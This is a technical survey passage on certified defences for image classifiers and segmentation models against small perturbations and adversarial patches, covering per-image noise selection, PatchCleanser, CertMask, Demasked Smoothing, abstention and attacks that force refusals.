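All of these methods use the same σ for every input, although some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. The defender cannot simply try several levels and keep the largest radius. Suppose a picture gets a certificate at σ = 0.5, and an attacker moves it to a point where the procedure would choose σ = 0.25. The certificate does not cover the vote at that noise level.

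*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) proves that the noise level σ may vary between images as long as it stays constant around each one. If the chosen σ does not change within distance Rσ of an image, and the class predicted with that σ does not change within distance Rc, the certificate is valid up to the smaller of the two distances. If the guarantees for σ and for the class have error probabilities α and β, the certificate is wrong with probability at most α + β.

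The method uses randomized smoothing twice, first to choose a noise level and then to classify the picture. A small network predicts which noise level to use from each of several denoised copies of the picture, and the most common prediction is chosen. The size of the majority gives Rσ, the radius within which that choice is stable. The classifier then predicts the class from copies made at the chosen level, and its majority gives a second radius. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, so if the noise level is stable up to 0.8 and the class up to 1.1, it is 0.8. Choosing the noise level this way adds about 60% to the computing time.

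To train the small network, Sun and colleagues first estimate the certified radius of each training picture at every candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. The main classifier can stay fixed or be fine-tuned afterwards. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for all | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
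| σ = 0.5 for all | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen per picture, fixed classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Chosen per picture, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Choosing σ separately for each picture has limited benefit for a fixed classifier, though Sun and colleagues describe the result as a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Using σ = 0.5 for every picture gives higher certified accuracy at each radius shown up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 does better at 2.0. Choosing per picture helps mainly when one system has to certify both small and large radii. A defender who knows the likely attack size would do better to choose one σ for it.

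The method improves on Multiscale, an earlier method for varying the noise level. At radius 0.5 it certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 39.2% for Multiscale. It can also send each picture to a classifier suited to the chosen noise level, so an owner could combine several existing models without retraining them.

### How much each method trains

The next table lists each defence's ImageNet results and the amount of training it needs. It includes DMAE, which Deng and colleagues list as a competing method. DMAE's developers pretrain a transformer to restore noisy images with parts hidden, then fine-tune it as a classifier.

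| Method | Trained for the defence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Nothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, ViT-L | An adapter of about 0.3 million weights and the last layer | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | The classifier, 87 million weights | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuned | A noise selector and the classifier | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not reported |
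| DMAE, ViT-L | The whole model, 304 million weights | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Deng and colleagues also list 77.2% at radius 0.5 for DiffSmooth, which adds noise again to each denoised picture and takes another vote. This is higher than any figure in the table. However, DiffSmooth needs several times as many classifier runs, and its CIFAR-10 versions use classifiers trained on noise.

At radius 0.5, the adapted and retrained models in these comparisons have certified accuracy at most about six points higher than the pipeline with no additional training. At radius 3.0, several of them nearly double its certified accuracy. Leaving a classifier completely unchanged therefore makes the most sense against small attacks, or when the defender has no access to the weights.

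Small differences between papers mean little, because the same pipeline can give different results when different researchers run it. When Sun and colleagues reran the fixed ImageNet pipeline with the same denoiser and the same kind of classifier, they certified 24.0% at radius 2.0, compared with the original 29.5%.

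## Hiding parts of the image and filling them in

The denoising pipelines of the previous section are of little use against an adversarial patch. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of an ImageNet picture and contains 3,072 pixel values. Changing all of them by their full range moves the picture an L2 distance of about 55, while the denoising pipelines certify radii of at most 3. But the attacker cannot change the other 98% of the picture, so a defender who knew where the patch was could hide it and classify the rest. Patch defences differ mostly in how they work without knowing the patch's location.

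### Earlier defences that needed special models

Some early defences tried to find the patch from its appearance. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke two of them in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. One dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do inside a patch. With this defence, an ImageNet classifier kept 78% accuracy against an ordinary attack with a 42 × 42 patch, but only 14% against an attack that took the dampening into account. With the other defence, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%.

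Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defence against patches, using interval bound propagation (IBP). For one patch position, every pixel value inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its exact value. IBP then computes a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over the other classes. The image is certified only if this minimum is positive at every patch position, and a 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

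Training their largest network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained it on a few positions at a time and checked all of them only when computing the certificate. The network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy, whereas a network of this design can reach about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

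Derandomized smoothing replaces the bounds with a vote. The defender shows the classifier only a narrow vertical band of the picture, repeats this for every band position and counts the answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, give the number of bands that a patch of width v can touch as

Δ = v + b − 1,

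where b is the width of a band. The attacker can at most take Δ votes from the leading class and give them to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2Δ is safe. With 224 bands of width 19 and a patch of width 32, Δ is 50 and the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. The classifier also has to recognise an object from a strip less than a tenth as wide as the picture, which normally requires training it on such strips.

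A related group of defences uses networks with small receptive fields, in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. A patch can then corrupt only a limited number of features, and the defender combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted ones. But small receptive fields also make the network less accurate. Xiang and colleagues compared these defences on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the picture.

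| Defence | What the model must be | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | Trained on narrow bands | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Clipped BagNet | Built with small receptive fields | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| BagCert | Built with small receptive fields and trained for the certificate | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | Built with small receptive fields | 54.6% | 26.0% |

None of them can protect a finished model of an ordinary design.

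### PatchCleanser's masks and its two rounds

PatchCleanser, the masking defence of Xiang and colleagues that works with any classifier, needs at least one mask that covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide to cover every patch of width p. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch of width 32 and six masks in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64. The first mask covers columns 0 to 63 and the second starts at column 33. A patch that starts at column 32 just fits under the first mask, and one that starts at column 33 fits under the second. The full set has 36 square masks, each of which hides about 8% of the picture.

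At least one of the 36 masked copies is therefore free of the patch, and the classifier probably classifies it correctly. The attacker may control the answers on all the others, so a majority vote would often choose the attacker's class. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to find the clean copy.

1. Run the classifier on all 36 masked copies. If the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, note the majority answer. Take each copy with a different answer, add every mask in turn as a second mask, and run the classifier again.
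3. If all the two-mask answers for such a copy match its one-mask answer, return that answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the model labels 30 of the masked copies "cat", four "fox" and two "dog". When the defender adds second masks to a "fox" copy, one of them covers the patch and the answer changes, so "fox" fails the test. On the "dog" copy whose first mask already covers the patch, a second mask only hides a little more of the unaltered picture. The answer stays "dog", so the defence returns it.

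The certificate requires the classifier to give the right answer on the clean picture under every pair of masks, a condition Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. A pair can be the same mask twice, so this includes each mask on its own. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check.

The proof covers the three ways the defence can return an answer. Let m* be a mask that covers the patch. The attacked and clean pictures are identical under m*, so the classifier is right on the masked copy.

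- If all one-mask answers agree, they agree with the answer under m*, which is right.
- A wrong minority answer can never pass the test. One of the second masks is m*, and it gives the right answer, which contradicts the wrong one.
- The defence returns the majority answer only if no minority answer passes. If the majority were wrong, the copy under m* would be in the minority, and it would pass, because two-mask correctness guarantees the right answer under m* and any other mask. The majority must therefore be right.

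No step depends on what the patch looks like or how the classifier works inside.

### How much depends on fine-tuning

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a ViT reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. The undefended ViT has 84.8% clean accuracy, so the defence lowers it by 0.9 points. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of every earlier defence in the table above.

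These results, however, come from a classifier that Xiang and colleagues had fine-tuned on pictures with two random squares hidden, each covering about a third of the picture. They describe the fine-tuning as optional and report results without it in an appendix. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the larger pictures (ImageNet and Flowers-102) or 2.4% of the smaller ones.

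| Test set | Classifier | Without masked training | With masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 83.6% / 59.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 81.1% / 41.6% | 81.6% / 53.0% |
| Flowers-102 | ViT | 99.6% / 96.3% | 99.6% / 98.0% |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet | 93.9% / 61.0% | 96.9% / 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.9% / 77.5% | 98.7% / 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.3% / 39.4% | 97.8% / 78.8% |
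| House numbers (SVHN) | ViT | 96.3% / 18.4% | 97.8% / 71.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet | 96.6% / 0.9% | 96.9% / 65.3% |

Without changes to the model, the ImageNet figure is 59.4%, still more than twice the best earlier result. But the same wrapper certifies less than 1% of house-number images with an unmodified ResNet. Transformers do better than ResNets throughout, probably because missing parts of an image affect them less.

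The results on house numbers suggest that the method fails when a small detail decides the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on German road signs. PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of signs against a 2.4% patch with a naturally trained ResNet-50, and only 1.7% with a smaller network. The smaller network's error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge of the sign, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. A limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80 once a mask hides the digits, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

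They then trained both networks on signs hidden under random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each network only once, but a difference of more than 50 points is far too large to come from the random seed.

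Without masked training, the wrapper slightly lowered accuracy under an actual attack. Patches aimed at the undefended ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 76.6%, and adding PatchCleanser reduced it to 74.6% because the classifier made so many mistakes on masked signs. With masked training, the defended accuracy was 85.7%. The attack was fairly weak, since it tried one random position per picture and was not adapted to the defence.

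An owner can measure the certified accuracy of an unchanged classifier before deciding whether to fine-tune it, because the check for two-mask correctness needs only labelled test pictures and the ability to run the model.

### Why one round of masks is not enough

PatchCleanser may have to test many pairs of masks, and *CertMask* attempts to avoid the second round. In this method, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, place the masks so densely that k of them cover the patch wherever it lies. They write k as a product of two whole numbers, a × b. A mask of width M covers a patch of width p in M − p horizontal positions, so masks that start (M − p)/a pixels apart cover each position a times. The same holds vertically with b. For a square picture of width L, the number of masks is

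⌈aL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − p)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Their main ImageNet test against a 2% patch used masks of width 48 and k = 3 × 2 = 6. With a patch of width 32, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

The defence runs the classifier once per mask and applies this voting rule:

- if all answers agree, return that answer;
- if they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, return that class;
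- otherwise, return the majority class.

The idea seems to be that the six copies without the patch give the true class and all the others give the attacker's class, so a class with exactly six votes must be the true one. But the attacker has no reason to change the answer on all the others. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the patch makes the classifier answer "cat" on all but one of the copies where it is visible. "Dog" then has seven votes and "cat" has 1,169. No class has exactly six votes, so the rule returns the majority class, "cat".

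The attacker can also exploit the rule that the defence returns the class with exactly six votes. If the patch produces "dog" on one of the copies where it is visible, "fox" on six and "cat" on the remaining 1,163, then "fox" is the only class with exactly six votes, so the defence returns it. If "dog" and "fox" both have six votes, the rule does not determine which one to return.

The first kind of failure may happen without a deliberate attack on the rule. With this spacing, about 150 masks overlap a patch in the middle of the picture, but only six cover it completely. The rest hide part of the patch, which weakens it. If the model predicts the true class on any of those copies, that class has more than six votes and the rule no longer selects it.

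A better voting rule could not repair the method if the certificate checks only single masks on the clean picture. An attacked picture might be classified as "dog" when masks cover the top left corner and as "cat" when they cover the bottom right. It could be a dog with a patch in the top left or a cat with a patch in the bottom right, and for some classifiers both originals would pass every single-mask check. The defence has to give one answer for the attacked picture, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two originals.

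Two-mask correctness rules this case out. The two originals differ only in those corners, so they become identical when masks cover both, and the classifier cannot label one "dog" and the other "cat". The guarantee therefore depends on the second mask in PatchCleanser's condition.

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for CertMask, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Their four theorems concern how many masks the defender needs to cover every patch position. None proves that the vote returns the right class, so the 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy. Single masks can support a weaker guarantee, that an attack which changes the answer will raise an alert. Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3% for a defence of that kind. This is close to 75.5%, so CertMask's result may mostly reflect how often the classifier is right under every single mask.

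### Filling in the hidden parts

PatchCleanser leaves a blank rectangle in the image, which can cause errors in a model that was not trained on masked images. Imputation replaces the hidden part with a guess before the image is passed to the base model. For images, researchers usually call this inpainting, and ready-made models exist for it.

Filling in the hidden parts of an image matters most in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class such as "road" or "sky" to every pixel. A classifier can recognise a dog with its tail hidden, but a segmentation model must also label the pixels under the mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, the first certified patch defence for this task. It needs no training or fine-tuning of the segmentation model, and it can provide certified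 recovery, which guarantees that a pixel's class stays the same under attack.

1. Divide the picture into columns as wide as the largest expected patch.
2. Make five masked copies. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each hides the rest.
3. Let an inpainting model fill in the hidden columns of each copy.
4. Run the segmentation model on the five completed pictures.
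5. For each pixel, return the class with the most votes. Certify the pixel if all five votes agree.

A patch no wider than a column can overlap at most two neighbouring columns. Each column is visible in only one copy, so the patch can influence at most two of the five votes. In general, let K be the number of copies and T the largest number that a patch can influence. Yatsura and colleagues prove that a pixel's class cannot change if

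K ≥ 2T + 1 and all K votes agree.

The attacker can change at most T votes, so the original class keeps a majority of at least K − T ≥ T + 1 votes. With K = 5 and T = 2, the worst case is three votes to two.

Agreement matters here because there are so few votes. If the original result were four to one, the attacker could make it two to three by flipping two votes, and win.

This vote works, unlike CertMask's, because most copies don't contain the patch. But each copy hides about 80% of the picture, while a PatchCleanser mask hides 8%.

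### Why the proof does not depend on the inpainter

The inpainter receives only the masked picture. If a mask hides the whole patch, the inpainter receives the same input whether the original picture was attacked or clean. It therefore produces the same completed picture in both cases, and the segmentation model gives the same labels, even if the completed picture is inaccurate.

The inpainter must not have access to the hidden pixels, and it must always give the same output for the same input. If it uses random numbers, the defender has to fix them in advance or extend the proof to cover the probabilities.

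A bad inpainter can still make the defence useless. If it fills the columns with nonsense, the five votes will rarely agree and few pixels will get certificates. It can also produce five votes for the same wrong class, so Yatsura and colleagues count only pixels that are both certified and correct.

The same argument supports certified detection, which guarantees only that a change of class will raise an alert. Here each copy hides a single wide column, and the columns overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch. If the model assigns a pixel the same class in the original picture and in every completed copy, an attacker cannot change that class without causing a disagreement. The defence returns the base model's segmentation, so accuracy on clean pictures stays the same, though it also raises false alerts.

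### Results on street and indoor scenes

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a set of photographs labelled with 150 classes of object and surface. The base model was BEiT-B, a transformer, and the inpainter was ZITS, which its developers had trained on a different collection of scenes. The table gives the share of certified pixels and two measures averaged over classes. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified.

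| Measure | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.55% | 46.22% |
| mIoU on clean pictures | 53.08% | 24.92% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.55% | 12.98% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.33% | 41.26% |

Even against a patch half the size, recovery lowers mIoU on clean pictures from about 53% to 25%, so every user gets a much worse segmentation with or without an attack. PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point, but classification is an easier task and PatchCleanser hides much less of each picture.

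The figure of 46% certified pixels also makes recovery look better than it is. Most of those pixels probably belong to large surfaces such as walls, buildings and sky. Averaged over all classes, recovery certifies only 13% of a class's true pixels. It might still be useful in a system that mainly needs to locate the road, but it would not be useful in one that has to find pedestrians or traffic lights.

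The shape of the visible area makes a large difference. When the researchers used rows instead of columns, the share of certified pixels in recovery fell from 46.22% to 31.71%. They think columns do better because most scenes have a horizon, so a vertical strip usually crosses both sky and ground, while a horizontal strip may contain only one.

The method also works with other base models without adjustment. It certified 44.90% of pixels for recovery with PSPNet, an older convolutional network, and 46.14% with the Swin transformer. On COCO-Stuff, a second set of scenes, it certified only 29.51% with PSPNet.

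### How good the inpainter has to be

Yatsura and colleagues measured how much inpainting contributes by running the recovery defence on 200 ADE20K images with the Swin transformer and filling the hidden columns in three ways.

| Hidden columns filled by | Pixels certified and correct | mIoU on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ZITS | 47.05% | 19.09% |
| GIN, a weaker inpainter | 32.08% | 5.46% |
| Solid black | 18.59% | 1.10% |

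Black columns make the output nearly useless because the model treats them as objects in the scene. In detection, where each copy hides only one column, they still reduced the share of certified pixels from 62.89% to 21.19%.

GIN is far better than black columns but still not good enough, with an mIoU less than a third of that with ZITS. LaMa, another strong inpainter, came close to ZITS in a separate test on all the validation pictures, with 45.95% of pixels certified compared with 46.22%. An owner can therefore probably choose among good inpainters, but needs one that works on the kind of picture their model handles. These tests used ordinary scenes, and a general inpainter might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

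Another comparison shows why the share of certified pixels can mislead. The researchers adapted derandomized smoothing to segmentation by showing the model one band of the picture at a time and blacking out the rest. This certified 28.01% of pixels, but the mIoU was only 0.42%. The model usually labelled the black area as wall, so the vote labelled almost everything as wall, and walls are common in ADE20K.

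### Wrong guesses and hidden objects

An inpainter has no access to what a mask hides, so its most plausible fill may omit an object. If a mask covers a cyclist on an otherwise empty road, the most plausible fill is more road. The proof remains valid, but the defence may remove the cyclist from images used in the vote even when there is no attack.

We estimate that Demasked Smoothing will rarely certify objects narrower than about a fifth of the picture. In a square picture, a square patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 7% as wide as the picture, and so is each column. An object up to three columns wide touches at most four columns. Each of these columns is visible in only one of the five copies, so at least one copy hides the object completely. The inpainter must then rely on the surroundings alone, and it will usually fill in background. If the object is lost in three or more copies,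 it also disappears from the returned segmentation. This probably explains much of the fall in mIoU.

Better inpainting can't fully solve this, because the visible part of the picture doesn't contain the missing information. Smaller masks would help, but each mask must be at least as large as the patch.

A patch can also cover a small object completely, and then neither a defence nor a person can recover the right answer from the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified more ImageNet pictures when the main object was large. Certified accuracy by class ranged from 100%, for hamsters and African hunting dogs among others, to 4%, for screens and for Appenzellers, a breed of dog. Size cannot fully explain this range, since Appenzellers are not small. They look much like several other breeds, so a mask over their distinguishing markings may be enough to change the answer.

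### Assuming the size of the patch

All these certificates depend on an assumed maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, there may be positions where no mask covers it completely, and the proof fails. The defender can set a higher maximum, but this requires larger masks, which hide more of the image.

PatchCleanser certifies fewer pictures when its masks are built for larger patches. It certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures with masks for a 32 × 32 patch, 46.1% for 64 × 64, and 20.5% for 112 × 112, which is a quarter of the picture. Someone who expects a 32 × 32 patch but allows for four times its area would therefore lose 16 points of certified accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% even for the largest patch, so overestimating the patch size mainly lowers certified accuracy.

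The patch's shape matters too, because a long, thin patch can stick out from under a mask that would cover a square patch of the same area. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, from thin lines to squares. On 500 ImageNet pictures, they certified 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square. They certified 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. To handle two patches, the defender has to combine masks in pairs and then check all combinations of four masks.

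Yang and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the patch's size, so they try to estimate it from the attacked picture. Their method starts with large masks and shrinks them until the two-round test no longer finds a consistent answer. The patch should then be larger than the last mask but no larger than the one before. PatchCleanser or a similar defence can use this estimate.

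However, the method replaces one assumption with two others: that the patch covers at most a quarter of the picture, and that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. An attacker could easily violate the second assumption with a patch that works only when most of it is visible. The estimate would then be too small, and the certificate based on it would no longer hold. A fixed, generous limit is less convenient but easier to justify.

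### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

In deployment, the defender has only the received picture, which may already contain a patch. Demasked Smoothing can still give a useful certificate for recovery because it does not need true labels. As with L2 certificates, the certificate covers the change that would undo the attack, so the original picture must have given the same class.

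An attacked picture may not get such a certificate, though, because the patch may already have made the votes disagree. The certificate can be guaranteed in advance only if the clean picture withstands two patches, one for the real attack and one for the certificate. Each patch can influence T votes, so the condition becomes K ≥ 4T + 1, or nine copies with column masks. Yatsura and colleagues tested this only against a 0.1% patch and certified 41.96% of ADE20K pixels.

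This is harder with PatchCleanser, because its certificate depends on the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the base model's answer on the whole picture is used instead, a picture that was certified when clean can never be certified once a patch has changed that answer. This is because the mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which disagrees with the changed one.

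PatchCleanser still returns the right class for such a picture, but the defender cannot tell that this answer is guaranteed. *MRCert* addresses this by using combinations of up to four masks and treating pictures that seem clean differently from those that seem to contain a patch. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% certified accuracy for pictures attacked with a 16 × 16 pixel patch, where PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. That patch covers only 0.5% of the picture, so a guarantee for each incoming picture is still much harder to get than good certified accuracy on a test set.

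## Refusing to answer: abstention and attack detection

When a defence cannot guarantee an answer, it can decline to give one. Papers call this abstention, but they use the word for different events, each with its own guarantee. The vote may be too close to decide a winner, the answer may be clear but lack a large enough certificate, or the model's answers may be inconsistent in a way that suggests an attack.

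### When the vote is too close to call

In randomized smoothing, the class with the most votes among a few noisy copies of an input may lead only by luck. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure therefore applies a binomial test to the votes for the top two classes. The test gives the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these votes, would produce a split at least as uneven. The procedure returns the leading class if this probability is at most α, usually 0.001, and abstains otherwise.

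Suppose ten noisy copies produce nine votes for "dog" and one for "cat". Ten fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, with probability 22/1,024, or about 0.021, so the procedure abstains. It would abstain even if all ten votes were for "dog", because the probability would still be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 11 copies and a unanimous vote, the probability falls to 2/2,048, just under 0.001, and the procedure answers.

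Larger samples can settle closer votes. If only two classes receive votes, the leader needs 67 votes out of 100, but only about 5,165 out of 10,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or returns the class that the smoothed classifier would choose with unlimited noisy copies of the input. That class can still be wrong, and the procedure gives no certified radius.

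### When the certificate is too small

A service can also require a certificate at a fixed radius r and refuse every input that lacks one. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use certificates on incoming data. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the winning class needs about 84% of the votes. If it gets 80%, the image has a clear winner but a radius of only 0.42, so the service refuses it. Sampling more noisy copies would not help, because the classifier's true rate of choosing that class is only 80%.

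In segmentation, the service can refuse to label individual pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method that labels a pixel only if its top class has a probability above a threshold τ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Every labelled pixel keeps its class under any change to the image with L2 norm smaller than σΦ⁻¹(τ).

These refusals create a band along each boundary between classes. An attacker with a budget of r can push an answered picture into the band but not across it. Many pictures in the band may be safe.

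### How Minority Reports detects a patch

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified detection method for patches, which raises an alarm instead of recovering the right answer. Its simplest version, for a 5 × 5 patch on a 28 × 28 picture of a digit, works as follows.

1. Cover a 7 × 7 square with grey and classify the picture. Repeat this for every position of the square, which gives a 22 × 22 grid of predictions.
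2. Examine each 3 × 3 block of neighbouring predictions. If all nine agree, the block votes for that class. Otherwise it casts no vote.
3. If every vote is for the same class, return that class. If two or more classes have votes, raise an alarm and return no answer.

The grey square is two pixels wider than the patch, so nine neighbouring positions hide the patch completely. The predictions from these positions form a block that the attacker cannot influence. If that block votes for the true class, the attacker can either leave the final answer unchanged or introduce a second class and set off the alarm.

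A clean picture gets a certificate only if all 400 blocks vote for the same class. If one block abstains, the attacker might place the patch there and change all the other votes to a wrong class without raising an alarm.

The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on the average confidence in each block, ignoring the lowest of the nine values. A lower threshold produces more certificates but more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, one setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy (counting false alarms as errors) and 43.8% certified accuracy, while another gave 78.8% and 77.6%.

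Minority Reports is not strictly a wrapper, because McCoyd and colleagues trained the classifier on partly covered pictures and gave it an extra input marking the covered pixels. They found the defence extremely ineffective without this training.

Later detection methods, such as the detection version of Demasked Smoothing, can leave the base model's output unchanged because they use masked copies of the input only to determine where to raise alerts.

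### When an attack raises no alert

The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the clean picture would not have raised one either. Suppose a classifier labels a clean picture "dog", but labels it "cat" when a mask hides the dog's head. This inconsistency causes a false alert. An attacker can put a patch on the head that changes the label to "cat" for the full picture and under every other mask. The label under the head mask is already "cat", so all the labels agree and the attack goes undetected.

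*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Chan, 2025) presents HiCert, a masking method that can certify many pictures whose predictions are inconsistent or wrong. In the paper's experiments, HiCert certified more clean pictures than earlier detection methods and had a lower rate of missed warnings.

### What a 20% false-alert rate means

Yatsura and colleagues measured how often Demasked Smoothing raises an alert on a correctly labelled pixel in an unattacked picture. The rate was 20.04% for the BEiT-B model on ADE20K, and between 20.08% and 21.89% for four other combinations of model and test set.

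Correctly labelled pixels probably trigger alerts much more often in small and rare objects. Averaged over all ADE20K classes, the base model correctly labels 64.45% of a class's pixels, but only 32.55% are both correct and free of alerts. About half of the correct pixels in a typical class therefore trigger an alert. For large classes such as road and sky, the figures are 70.92% and 57.33%, so about a fifth of correct pixels trigger one.

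Ordinary pictures will therefore often contain alerts, so a user cannot treat every alert as evidence of an attack. The user could react only when alerts cover a large part of the picture, but an attacker who erases a single pedestrian might stay below that limit, and the guarantee would no longer help. The user could instead treat every pixel with an alert as unknown. This preserves the guarantee but loses a fifth of the correct labels even when nobody is attacking.

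### Certifying back to the clean input

A certificate for a received input x̃ is useful only if it reaches back to the original, which the defender never sees. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set it has to cover the inverse ball:

B⁻¹(x̃) = all inputs x from which the attacker could have reached x̃.

For L2 changes and patches, the inverse ball is the same as the attacker's set of allowed changes, because the reverse of an allowed change is also allowed. This is not always true for text. If an attacker may insert up to two words, the original is the received text with up to two words deleted, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions rather than further insertions.

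A certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that adversarial examples can have certificates too. An attacker who alters a picture by an L2 distance of 2.0 might obtain a wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.5. That certificate is valid, but the clean picture lies outside the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on. This seems too strong, since they accept that an attack has not changed the answer if the attacker's limit is known and the certificate covers it. Their warning applies when the real attacker exceeds that limit or when users mistake a stable answer for a correct one. They also warn that certificates can help attackers search for adversarial examples, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

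An attack can also shrink the certificate. With randomized smoothing, moving an image by a distance d reduces its certified radius by at most d. A service that answers only when the certified radius is at least r will therefore still answer after an attack of size r if the clean image had a radius of at least 2r. If the clean radius was between r and 2r, the attack cannot change the predicted class, but it may be able to force a refusal.

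*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports a smoothed ImageNet classifier with 48.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 42.2% at 1.0, both with σ = 0.5. Leaving aside sampling error, a service that answered only when it could certify radius 0.5 would still give a correct, certified answer for 42.2% of pictures after any attack of that size. For another 6.6%, an attacker might force a refusal.

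### Forcing a refusal

The main objection to abstention is that an attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to make the system useless by forcing it to refuse. Xiang and colleagues note that a patch attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their prediction procedure, where a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the top two classes close to a tie.

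Using more noisy copies reduces this weakness. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% share for the winning class, the certified radius was 0.64. With 100 copies, the procedure answers about 99.9% of the time if the winner's true share is at least 80%. By the worst-case formula, the share stays at or above 80% for changes of up to 0.22. With 10,000 copies, a share of about 53% is enough, which raises the limit to 0.60.

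In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) analyse what refusals do to the wider system. If a is the share of inputs that the model refuses, then

average usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback,

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Suppose the model is right on 95% of the inputs it answers, and the fallback is right on 60% of the inputs the model refuses. If the model refuses 5% of inputs, the system is right 93% of the time, but if an attacker raises refusals to 90%, this falls to 64%. Costs can rise even faster. If the fallback is a human review that costs 1,000 times as much as a prediction, the average cost per input is 11 times that of the model alone at 1% refusals and 501 times at 50%.

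Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertified malware checks to human reviewers. An attacker who triggers many refusals could overwhelm the reviewers and delay every update. In another example, a sticker on a road sign forces drivers to take over from their self-driving cars.

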